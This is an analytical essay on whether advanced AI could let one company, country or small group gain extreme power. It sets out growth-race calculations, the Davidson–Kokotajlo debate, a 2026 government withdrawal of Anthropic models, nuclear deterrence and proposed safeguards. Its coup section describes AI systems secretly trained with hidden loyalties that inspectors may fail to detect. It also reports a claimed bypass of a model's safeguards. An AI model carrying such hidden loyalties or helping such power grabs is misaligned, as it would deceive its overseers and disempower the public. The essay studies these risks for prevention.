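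Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main inventions secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson thinks this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders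 and users.

Hanson had made a related argument in 2006, in *Two draft papers*, a message to a mailing list. Ideas move far more easily within one person's head than between people, yet each person invents so little that most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people. An AI system that improved itself in isolation would therefore need an enormous advantage. For example, a company with 1% of the world's research capacity that used only its own ideas would have to be about 100 times as productive as other researchers to keep up with them. A secretive company could still read what others publish and buy their tools, so it would need a smaller advantage.

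Hanson also argues from history. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he counts only three sudden and lasting jumps in growth over the last few million years: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks that all three came mainly from better ways to share innovations, and that the gains spread more equally each time. He himself calls these three cases weak evidence.

Hanson thinks growth could become very fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's post, quotes his prediction that the world economy may double every few months or faster after a transition sometime in the next few centuries. But Hanson doubts that one team could produce most of that growth. In 2014 he compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a single blacksmith creating it.

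Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve one another strongly enough. Computers helped engineers write programs but did little to make the engineers think better. An AI system that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to design. Engelbart also depended on other companies for chips and electricity, and his team's inventions could not make either cheaper. Yudkowsky argued that a group with advanced nanotechnology could make its own materials and collect its own energy, so each improvement would speed up the next without outside help. He also expected AI projects to share little, because their systems would be too different for one to use another's improvements.

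Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about sharing, since AI developers now copy one another's methods within months. Hanson's prediction about the number of developers has been less accurate. In his post *How Different AGI Software*, he argued that if AGI followed the usual pattern of software, many teams at many firms would create it, with none very far ahead. The leaders are indeed close together, but only a few companies make the best general-purpose models.

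Hanson's other arguments count more against small teams than against large companies. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, as quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he says that the overall design of AI systems has made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, and that better algorithms seem to follow from better hardware. If so, a small team, however clever, has little chance, but a company that owns a large part of the world's chips might have a better one.

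### Davidson's two steps

Davidson considers such a company at the end of his Forethought essay on countries. The company has months or years rather than a weekend, and it can use AI workers to find the thousands of small insights that Engelbart's team lacked.

In the first step, the company gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. AI would soon do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour. It still could not produce most of the world's economic output, because production also needs machines, buildings and materials, which mostly belong to others.

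In the second step, the company acquires more physical capital than everyone else combined. It has to do this before its monopoly ends, because otherwise the others would then have equally good AI and more factories to use it in.

Davidson rules out buying the capital. At $1 trillion a year, which is more than the American government spends on physical capital, the company would need 400 years to match the $400 trillion he assumes the rest of the world owns. It would have to build factories that could build more factories. He supposes, generously, that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

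$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has. If it doubled once a year instead, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

A company has one advantage over a country in that its managers can turn down any sale that would help rivals. Davidson also points out that an AI company that needed partners would have no particular reason to choose American ones. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would have a lot to offer.

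### How long overtaking takes

Davidson's sum is one case of a more general formula. If the company starts with capital K_seed and everyone else has K_rest, and the two grow at continuous rates g_company and g_rest, the company overtakes everyone else after

t = ln(K_rest / K_seed) / (g_company − g_rest).

Hanson's argument is about the denominator of this fraction. When innovations spread quickly, the two growth rates are nearly equal, so the company would take a very long time to overtake the rest of the world, even if both grow fast.

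The table uses $400 trillion for the rest of the world's capital.

| Seed | Company doubles every | Rest stands still | Rest grows 3% a year | Rest doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | year | 8.6 years | 9.0 years | 17.3 years |
| $1 trillion | 6 months | 4.3 years | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
| $1 trillion | month | 8.6 months | 8.7 months | 9.0 months |
| $250 billion | year | 10.6 years | 11.1 years | 21.3 years |
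| $250 billion | 6 months | 5.3 years | 5.4 years | 7.1 years |
| $250 billion | month | 10.6 months | 10.7 months | 11.1 months |

The company's doubling time matters far more than its starting capital. Starting with $250 billion instead of $1 trillion requires only two extra doublings. But to outgrow the rest of the world from $250 billion during a six-month lead, the company would have to double its capital about every 17 days. For comparison, Amazon is forecast to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Most of that will pay for data centres and warehouses, which can't build robots, so the starting capital would have to come on top of it.

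The value of the rest of the world's capital also has a limited effect on how fast the company would have to grow. Much of that capital consists of houses, shops and offices, which would do little to help an automated economy grow. If only a tenth of the $400 trillion were useful for growth, a company with $1 trillion of useful capital would need 5.3 doublings to match the rest of the world, instead of 8.6. To do so in nine months, it would still have to double its capital about every seven weeks.

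Income from other business would help the company more if its capital grew slowly. Suppose the company also invests $1 trillion a year from selling AI. If its capital doubles every year, it overtakes the rest of the world in 7.4 years instead of 8.6. If its capital doubles every month, the extra money lets it overtake the rest of the world about five days sooner.

### When the clock starts

In the first version of the argument, Davidson used the growth rate he expected immediately after AGI. With the one-year doubling time from *The Industrial Explosion*, the company falls far short of outgrowing the rest of the world. A commenter asked why he had chosen the growth rate immediately after AGI, since the company's AI would continue to improve.

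Davidson's reason was that manufacturers learn by producing. Once other countries and companies had AGI, the next doubling of their capital would add more than the AI company had ever built, so they would learn more than it had. They would then have more and better factories.

He now thinks this reasoning gives too little weight to the quality of the company's AI, because a much smarter system might learn more from each machine. On his revised view, the company's time to overtake the others should be counted from the end of the software intelligence explosion. By then, it has far better AI than it had at AGI and has had longer to experiment with robots. It has to overtake the others in physical capital before they catch up in AI, which they will do after some months. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that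 such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into a shorter time.

Davidson sketched a way to model how each side's technology would improve:

g_A = (KᵃCᵇ)^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology for making physical capital, and g_A is its growth rate. K is the amount of physical capital being produced, C is cognitive labour, and the exponents a and b add up to one. A lower λ means adding more research in parallel helps less, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology improves.

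Suppose a and b are both one-half, λ is one and both sides start with the same technology. A company that produces 1/400 as much capital as everyone else needs 400 times their cognitive labour to improve its technology as fast as they do. If the others' AI catches up and both sides have equal cognitive labour, the company's technology improves only a twentieth as fast.

The company would also have an advantage that Davidson's simple calculations leave out. It would build its capital over many doublings, so it could use experiments on each generation of machines to improve the next. The rest of the world could build as much capital in a single doubling, but it would have to run most of its experiments at once.

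### What shortening doubling times do

Davidson's original sum keeps the doubling time constant. If it instead starts at T and gradually shortens, halving with every m doublings, then n doublings take

t = T × (m / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−n/m)).

With m = 3, the company can complete nine doublings in nine months even if the initial doubling time is 2.4 months. The results vary widely across Davidson and Hadshar's range for m, which is one to five. The next table assumes a seed of $250 billion and an initial doubling time of one month.

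| Doublings before the doubling time halves | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|
| It never halves | 10.6 months |
| 5 | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 4.0 months |
| 1 | 1.4 months |

Davidson thinks a company would most plausibly outgrow the rest of the world if it had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots whose number doubled every month when the software explosion ended, then faster and faster. Without that acceleration, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months, or 4% of what everyone else has. With the acceleration set at m = 5, it would succeed with less than two weeks to spare.

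He would still bet against the company, though he finds its success more plausible than when he first wrote the essay. He doubts that it could invest $1 trillion in physical capital before the software explosion ended, and he considers a nine-month lead generous. In the company's favor, he notes that the rest of the world would not use all of its capital for growth.

The initial doubling time is also a good reason to bet against the company. If it is a year instead of a month, a company starting at $250 billion would take about four years to overtake the rest of the world, even with m = 3. Construction delays make a one-month doubling time harder to achieve. By the earlier formula for such delays, capital that takes a month to install would have to produce nearly 17 times its own value each year to double every month, compared with 0.8 times in the earlier example. If installation took six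 months, the figure would be more than 500. The company would therefore need machines that it could put to work within days or weeks, without waiting for ordinary factory buildings.

### The disagreement about physical speed

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks it more likely than Davidson does that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. They debated this in the comments on the Forethought essay, using the scenario's fictional AI company, OpenBrain, as an example. They disagree partly about how fast superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could build things.

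Kokotajlo argues that if AI speeds up progress 100-fold, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson accepts that such a lead could be worth a lot. If the software explosion were as fast as in *AI 2027*, he guesses that a six-month lead might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter.

Davidson expects progress in software to level off. If industry still had years of rapid growth ahead at that point, the others could catch up. Kokotajlo instead expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thinks that by the time the others had similar AI, OpenBrain would already have more than half of the world's capital, measured by how useful that capital is for further growth.

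In Kokotajlo's fastest scenario, superintelligent AI works out the theory of tiny self-copying robots, tests the designs in perhaps thousands of laboratories that OpenBrain has paid for, and builds the robots, all within three months. He puts the probability between 5% and 50%. Davidson agrees that it is above 5%, so their estimates for this scenario may be similar. But Davidson doesn't know whether capital could double in under three months so soon after a software explosion. He thinks it would be more likely if the explosion came later, because robotics would have had more time to improve.

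Kokotajlo argues that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead. He drops this claim for the case where the United States has more than ten times as much computing power, because he thinks the Americans would then catch up quickly. By the same reasoning, a company with the best software could lose its lead to rivals with many more chips, and no company now owns most of the world's chips.

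Engineers could eventually settle much of this disagreement by measuring how long an automated factory takes to build another. The recent growth of humanoid robot production would be a misleading guide, because robot makers buy parts from many other companies, whose factories grow much more slowly.

### Whether suppliers could hold out for a share

The other disagreements are mostly about strategy and persuasion. OpenBrain could build faster by using existing companies' machines and expertise, but those companies might refuse to help unless they received a large share of the gains. Hanson made the same point in 2008 in a list of things that make competition more or less equal, noting that when firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain too.

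Davidson's main example is again ASML, which could wait for the second-best AI company to catch up instead of accepting OpenBrain's offer. If OpenBrain tried to do without ASML, the second company could team up with ASML and win back part of the lead. This threat would be very strong in Davidson's original calculation, because with a $1 trillion seed and monthly doublings, OpenBrain needs 8.6 of its nine months. A supplier could make it miss the deadline by delaying it two weeks.

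Paying suppliers would also slow OpenBrain down. If they demanded a third of the new capital its factories produced, OpenBrain's capital would double every month and a half instead of every month, and the suppliers' share would count towards everyone else's total. OpenBrain would need more than 14 months to overtake everyone else, even if the suppliers never reinvested what they received. If they demanded half or more, OpenBrain would never own a majority of all capital, however fast the factories multiplied.

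Kokotajlo thinks OpenBrain could get around ASML by stealing its data, buying it in a hostile takeover, or bribing its employees or directors. OpenBrain could also pay ASML's suppliers to work for it instead, and build its own machines in less than six months. He adds that ASML is close to the best example of a supplier with real power. Robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing come from many companies, which would find it hard to jointly refuse to supply OpenBrain.

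Davidson agrees that ASML's monopoly is unusually strong, but he thinks many other parts of the chip industry have monopolies about as strong as TSMC's. He doubts that hacking would work, because these companies already guard against it by keeping secrets on machines without an internet connection, and because some of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Buying from ASML's suppliers would take many months, since ASML built its factories from years of those suppliers' output.

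Davidson has the better argument if OpenBrain's lead is only six to nine months. Even a successful takeover of ASML would use up some of that time, and a failed one could use up all of it. But much of Kokotajlo's case depends on AI that is far better than people at persuading and planning, and Davidson accepts that such AI would make it easier for OpenBrain to keep most of the gains.

### Whether money would still buy anything

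Suppliers could earn a great deal from OpenBrain, and governments could tax it, even if it kept growing faster than they did. Davidson argues that they could spend the money on AI and advanced machines, and then compete with OpenBrain.

Kokotajlo replies that OpenBrain would not sell them what they needed. It would keep its best AI and machines for itself and sell the second-best, and other companies' products would be far worse than either. He imagines it selling drugs, films, software and other profitable products to buy raw materials and labour for its own robot economy. Once that economy was larger than everyone else's, OpenBrain would no longer need their goods, and their cash would be almost worthless.

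Suppliers who foresaw this would have good reason to refuse cash. ASML could ask for shares in OpenBrain, a fixed fraction of its robots, or access to its best AI. Any of these would give ASML part of OpenBrain's growth instead of money that might soon buy nothing. A copper mine with hundreds of competitors would have much less bargaining power, because OpenBrain could buy copper elsewhere. Kokotajlo's argument about money therefore applies more strongly to ordinary suppliers than to monopolists, unless ASML's managers failed to see what was coming or OpenBrain's AI talked them out of their demands.

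### Whether the leader would slow its rivals

Waiting is only an option for the supplier if someone else catches up. Kokotajlo expects OpenBrain to realise that a rival will match its AI in six months, and to use that time to slow the rival down. He thinks a company might break the law if it expected to get away with it. OpenBrain might also persuade the government to combine the country's computing power in one project to compete with China. The agreement could then put OpenBrain's managers in charge, or require the project to run mainly OpenBrain's AI.

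Davidson says Kokotajlo's strongest argument is that OpenBrain might be able to hold back its rivals for years. Whether it could depends on whether it dares to sabotage them and on how much better its AI is at strategy and persuasion. A six-month lead might give OpenBrain much better engineers but not the ability to manipulate governments, which can also act against it.

If OpenBrain's monopoly lasted longer, it could outgrow the rest of the world with factories that multiplied much more slowly. The table shows how fast its capital would have to double if everyone else's stayed the same.

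| Length of monopoly | From $1 trillion | From $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | every 21 days | every 17 days |
| 9 months | every 32 days | every 26 days |
| 3 years | every 4.2 months | every 3.4 months |
| 10 years | every 13.9 months | every 11.3 months |

If OpenBrain started with $1 trillion and had a three-year monopoly, its capital would have to double at the fast end of the speeds Binder considers possible with existing or past technology. With a ten-year monopoly, doubling about once a year would be enough. But the rest of the world's capital would probably grow during those ten years too, since others could use older AI to automate their own factories. If their capital doubled every two years while OpenBrain's doubled every year, OpenBrain would need to keep its monopoly for 17 years.

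## Whether a large share of output brings control, and who could stop it

A company that needed a decade or more to outgrow the rest of the world economy would be subject to some government's laws throughout. Governments can tax a company, forbid it to sell its products or seize it, and no company has an army to stop them. A large share of world output therefore brings control only if states let the company's owners keep that output.

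Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. They call AI-driven concentration of power extreme if AI helps one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and nobody can later contest or reverse the result. Hadshar asks more simply whether a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A company that produced half of world output but still paid its taxes and obeyed the courts would meet neither definition. Neither would a junta that ruled only the United States, because about 96% of people live elsewhere.

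### What a government can do to a company

A government could limit the power of Halden Robotics, the hypothetical company worth $5,120 billion, in several ways. It could raise the tax on Halden's $192 billion profit from $32 billion to $96 billion, which would take income from the shareholders but leave the directors in charge. Regulators could restrict what Halden builds and, through export controls, which foreigners it sells to. A court could split Halden into several companies with separate boards. Nationalising it would put the government in charge, but paying shareholders the market price would cost about 16% of a year's American GDP. Seizing it without payment would cost nothing at first, but other investors would then be afraid to build in that country.

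The break-up of AT&T was the largest in the United States since Standard Oil's. The Justice Department sued the telephone company in November 1974, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local networks, which became seven independent companies. It kept $34 billion of its roughly $150 billion in assets and 373,000 of its roughly one million employees.

Russia used tax law to take the oil company Yukos from its owners. Yukos was worth about $40 billion in October 2003, when police arrested its chief executive and main shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in Russia. The tax authorities then demanded about $27 billion. In December 2004 the government auctioned the subsidiary that pumped about 60% of Yukos's oil. An unknown company bought it for $9.35 billion, and within days the state oil company Rosneft bought that company. A tribunal in The Hague later ordered Russia to pay the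 main shareholders $50 billion, but Russia has not paid.

American courts would make such a seizure harder. In April 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. Governments have had wider powers in larger wars. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that Henry Ford's factories switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. He expects governments to treat AI as a security matter even in peacetime, because its military uses are obvious.

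### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government took a company's best products off the market within hours. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

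Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably used a type of letter that immediately requires a single company to get a licence, without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. One weakness in the legal argument is that customers who use a model over the internet never receive the model itself, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software.

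Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

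The order lasted less than three weeks. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government first let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

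The government gained limited control without owning any shares. It could stop Anthropic from selling a model, but it did not decide what the company built or who received the revenue. The threat of another order may matter more than the order itself. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode effectively turned the government's voluntary scheme for new models into a licensing system. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

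### What weakens these powers

Officials can cut off a supplier more easily if they have others. According to eWeek, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025, and American special forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The next month, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow their use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. OpenAI, Google and xAI were still available as suppliers.

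A monopolist could itself threaten a shutdown. Carvalho imagines AI companies staging the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country the software it depends on. If half of American output depended on one company's AI, an 18-day shutdown like June's would cost about $800 billion, or 2.5% of a year's GDP. Officials could try to keep the data centres running under new managers, but they would need the staff and the AI systems to cooperate.

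Companies can also lobby politicians not to use their powers. Davidson expects a company with an AI monopoly to fight antitrust cases in court, seek favourable regulation and warn that any disruption would damage the economy. It could easily afford to do so. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $16 billion on the 2024 American federal elections, which is 1.25% of the $1.28 trillion profit in the earlier example of an AI seller. Hadshar adds that AI could tailor a campaign to each member of Congress, though she thinks it is unclear how well that would work. Money doesn't guarantee success, since Standard Oil and AT&T were broken up despite their wealth.

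Slow legal procedures become a bigger problem when the economy grows fast.

| Measure | Time taken | Growth of a company that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up of AT&T, from lawsuit to split | 9 years | about 500-fold |
| Yukos, from arrest to forced sale | 14 months | 2.2-fold |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | hours | none |

A government that wanted to restrain such a company would need orders that take effect immediately, with any court case afterwards. It would also have to act while the company still depended on sales, because a sales ban would do little once the company's robots supplied one another with everything they needed. The government would then have to send police or soldiers to the factories.

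Governments also hesitate to use their powers because they compete for investment. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, companies would build in the state next door, and if the United States banned them, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Existing factories can't move, but they would quickly lose importance. In an economy that doubles every year, at least half of all capital is less than a year old, so a government that drove away new investment for three years would be left with an eighth of the capital it could have had.

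Governments have tried to limit this competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from most of it. Export controls carry a similar risk for the country that uses them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) interprets the June order as a warning to other countries not to rely on American AI.

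### Nuclear weapons and the power to coerce

A country whose economy outgrew all the others might still be unable to tell them what to do. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, raised this objection to Davidson's essay. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explain it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

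Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large economy to maintain the large, well-equipped forces required to resist coercion. The American economy is now about 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country, because each could threaten nuclear war to protect something it cared about enough, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. Winter-Levy argues that the side that cares more and will take the greater risk usually wins such a dispute, whatever the size of its economy.

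This protection depends on a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. A leading country could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles. Submarines are very hard to find because seawater blocks radar, and a single one may carry 200 warheads. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which they can hide under netting or surround with decoys. The United States is considering a missile defence that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

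An attacker would have to find nearly everything. Suppose a country has 12 missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 112 is

0.99¹¹² ≈ 32%.

To be 99% sure of destroying all its targets, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99% against each one. That figure assumes the chances are independent, and they might not be, because a new sensor that could find one submarine might find them all. But nobody could test the whole attack in advance.

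Davidson conceded that his essay should have discussed deterrence. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also have a large technological lead, which would probably let it remove the others' second-strike capability at some point. A commenter on his essay added that a country with most of its industry and many of its people in space would have less to fear from nuclear missiles. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also takes seriously the possibility of removing second-strike capability, but it lists daunting tasks that an attacker must complete simultaneously, including preventing a launch on warning and destroying every submarine within minutes.

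Winter-Levy has to assume that weaker countries will have time to respond to new threats. Many of the countermeasures are cheap, but countries can't use them against a method of attack they don't know about. Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change her conclusion.

Davidson has to assume that the leader can turn its advantage into weapons before the others catch up or attack, and that a president would risk the country's cities by trusting an AI system to have located every enemy warhead. Greater output alone would not be enough, because a two-year lead with yearly doublings gives a fourfold gain, much smaller than the advantage the United States already has over Russia. His reply therefore needs technology far beyond anything that exists, as he acknowledges when he mentions nanobots whose numbers double every month.

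Nuclear deterrence limits what a country can do with its output more than how much it can produce. Russia can credibly threaten nuclear war to protect its own government, but few would believe a threat to destroy New York because American factories were growing too fast. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the countries without them produce about 45% of world output. Many of them rely on American protection, which would not help them against the United States.

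### Taking over a state

A small group that seized a large state would immediately rule a country that produces a large share of world output, without having to build more than its rivals. The United States produces 25.5% of GWP and China 16.8%, or about 15% and 20% respectively at purchasing power parity. Buying a quarter of the world's capital, by contrast, would cost around $100 trillion, more than a hundred times Elon Musk's fortune.

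These shares are upper limits, because ruling a country doesn't mean deciding what every business in it makes. The group would have the most direct control over public spending, which is somewhat more than a third of GDP in the United States and about a third in China. Output might also fall if workers went on strike, investors fled or other countries imposed sanctions.

| Share of GWP at market exchange rates | United States | China |
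|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 25.5% | 16.8% |
| Whole economy, if output fell by a fifth | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Public spending | about 9.5% | about 5.5% |

Much of the public spending pays for pensions and health care, and cutting those would make enemies. China's state-owned companies produce perhaps another 4% of GWP. Even so, the smallest figure in the table is more than ten times the share of any existing company.

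Rich democracies have been very hard to seize by force. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 coup attempts since 1950. About half succeeded, but almost none of those were in rich democracies. Plotters need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that if advanced AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled the systems would need few human accomplices to seize power. Leaders might have the systems built to obey them personally, or someone might secretly train the systems to be loyal to a small group. A few senior people might also have exclusive access to AI that far surpassed everyone else's at strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes a more gradual possibility,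 in which political leaders use AI for surveillance and policing until no opponent can challenge them.

This argument assumes that armed forces would give AI systems a lot of power without adequate safeguards. Hadshar hopes they would be cautious but thinks competition between great powers could make them hurry. The plotters would also have to trust their own AI. They would have good reason not to stake their lives on it if they suspected that it had its own goals or that its developer had given it hidden loyalties. Coups have been rare in rich democracies, but this is only limited reassurance because all of those democracies have had human armies.

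A group that had seized a state would also find it easier than the government of an open economy to stop technology from spreading. Keeping AI at home would mean giving up income from foreign sales. Voters and shareholders would object, but a group that controlled the courts and the police could ignore them. It could also reduce leaks by replacing most engineers and officials with obedient AI.

But if the group seized power through a coup in Washington, America's alliances with other democracies would probably end. The group would then have only the American share of GWP, not the majority that the allies produce together, and the Dutch government might forbid ASML to supply it with chipmaking machines.

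### States that no longer need their people

Binder expects automation to weaken people's influence over their governments even without a coup. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes and fight wars, which has given citizens bargaining power. In the United States, more than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. If machines did the work and the fighting, a government could fund and defend itself without its people's support. Binder compares such governments to rulers who live on oil revenue and can ignore their people.

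Some research on oil states supports the comparison. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

Other research casts doubt on a simple "resource curse". Countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways, so a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some back to 1800. It found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when it found oil, and Norway was already a democracy and has remained one. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil can even help democracy in very unequal countries, because rich people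 have less reason to fear voters when oil pays for public services.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and kept much more of the profit. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from automation. AI companies would probably receive it first, whereas a state that owns its oil receives the revenue itself. Hadshar worries that governments funded mainly by AI companies would mostly serve those companies. Carvalho thinks that elites who no longer needed workers would have reason to cut public education and no reason to support a basic income.

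Norway's experience suggests that countries that are democratic before automation have a better chance of staying democratic. But Norway still needs its people. Most Norwegian workers have jobs outside the oil industry and pay taxes, and the army relies on conscripts. Even the Gulf monarchies need human soldiers and police. No country has had a government that could do without both workers and soldiers, so the research on oil states can't settle what would happen under one. Citizens of a fully automated state might still live well, as many citizens of the Gulf monarchies do, but have little say in government.

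### Proposed safeguards

Few people are working on how to prevent extreme concentration of power. Hadshar knows of a few dozen, and by September 2025 she had found only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. People who analyze the problem often follow the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Technical safeguards on AI systems mostly address military and political power, while spreading economic power depends more on law and taxation.

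A public fund could spread ownership by holding shares in AI companies and paying everyone a dividend, much as Alaska has done with part of its oil revenue since 1982. If such a fund owned a fifth of the AI seller with a profit of $1.28 trillion, and the company paid out all its profit, each American would receive about $750 a year. But the dividend would not give people control, because whoever appointed the fund's managers would decide how to vote its shares. A group that seized the state would therefore also get a fifth of the company's votes. Giving shares directly to individuals avoids this, but people may sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply.

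Another approach is to spread access to AI and computing power. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Hadshar suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States and sharing the most capable AI systems widely when that is safe. When it isn't safe, she would limit access to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. The main objection is that wider access could help people make biological weapons. Limiting access to trusted parties reduces this risk, but someone has to choose them, and a government seeking more power could choose its friends.

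Transparency rules would require developers to disclose what their systems can do, what instructions they train the systems to follow and how they use them internally. Hadshar also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. These measures could expose a plot early, but that would help only if someone still had the power to stop it. Disclosure can reveal valuable methods to rivals, and governments may be secretive themselves. An inspector might also fail to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system if the system is more capable than the tools used to examine it.

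To prevent sole control of AI systems, Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit them for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Others propose that more than one person should have to approve extreme actions by military AI, or that developers should train AI to obey the law. Requiring several approvals could slow a country's response to an attack, so governments might drop the rule in a crisis. Training AI to obey the law would be a weak protection against a group that could rewrite the law.

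Stronger government oversight of AI companies has a similar weakness. As Hadshar points out, it could make seizing power harder for a company's leaders but easier for government officials. Officials who can order a model withdrawn within hours might stop a dangerous company, but they could also shut down a company that refused to help them. Requiring a judge to approve such orders within a few days would limit this abuse, as long as the officials still obeyed judges.
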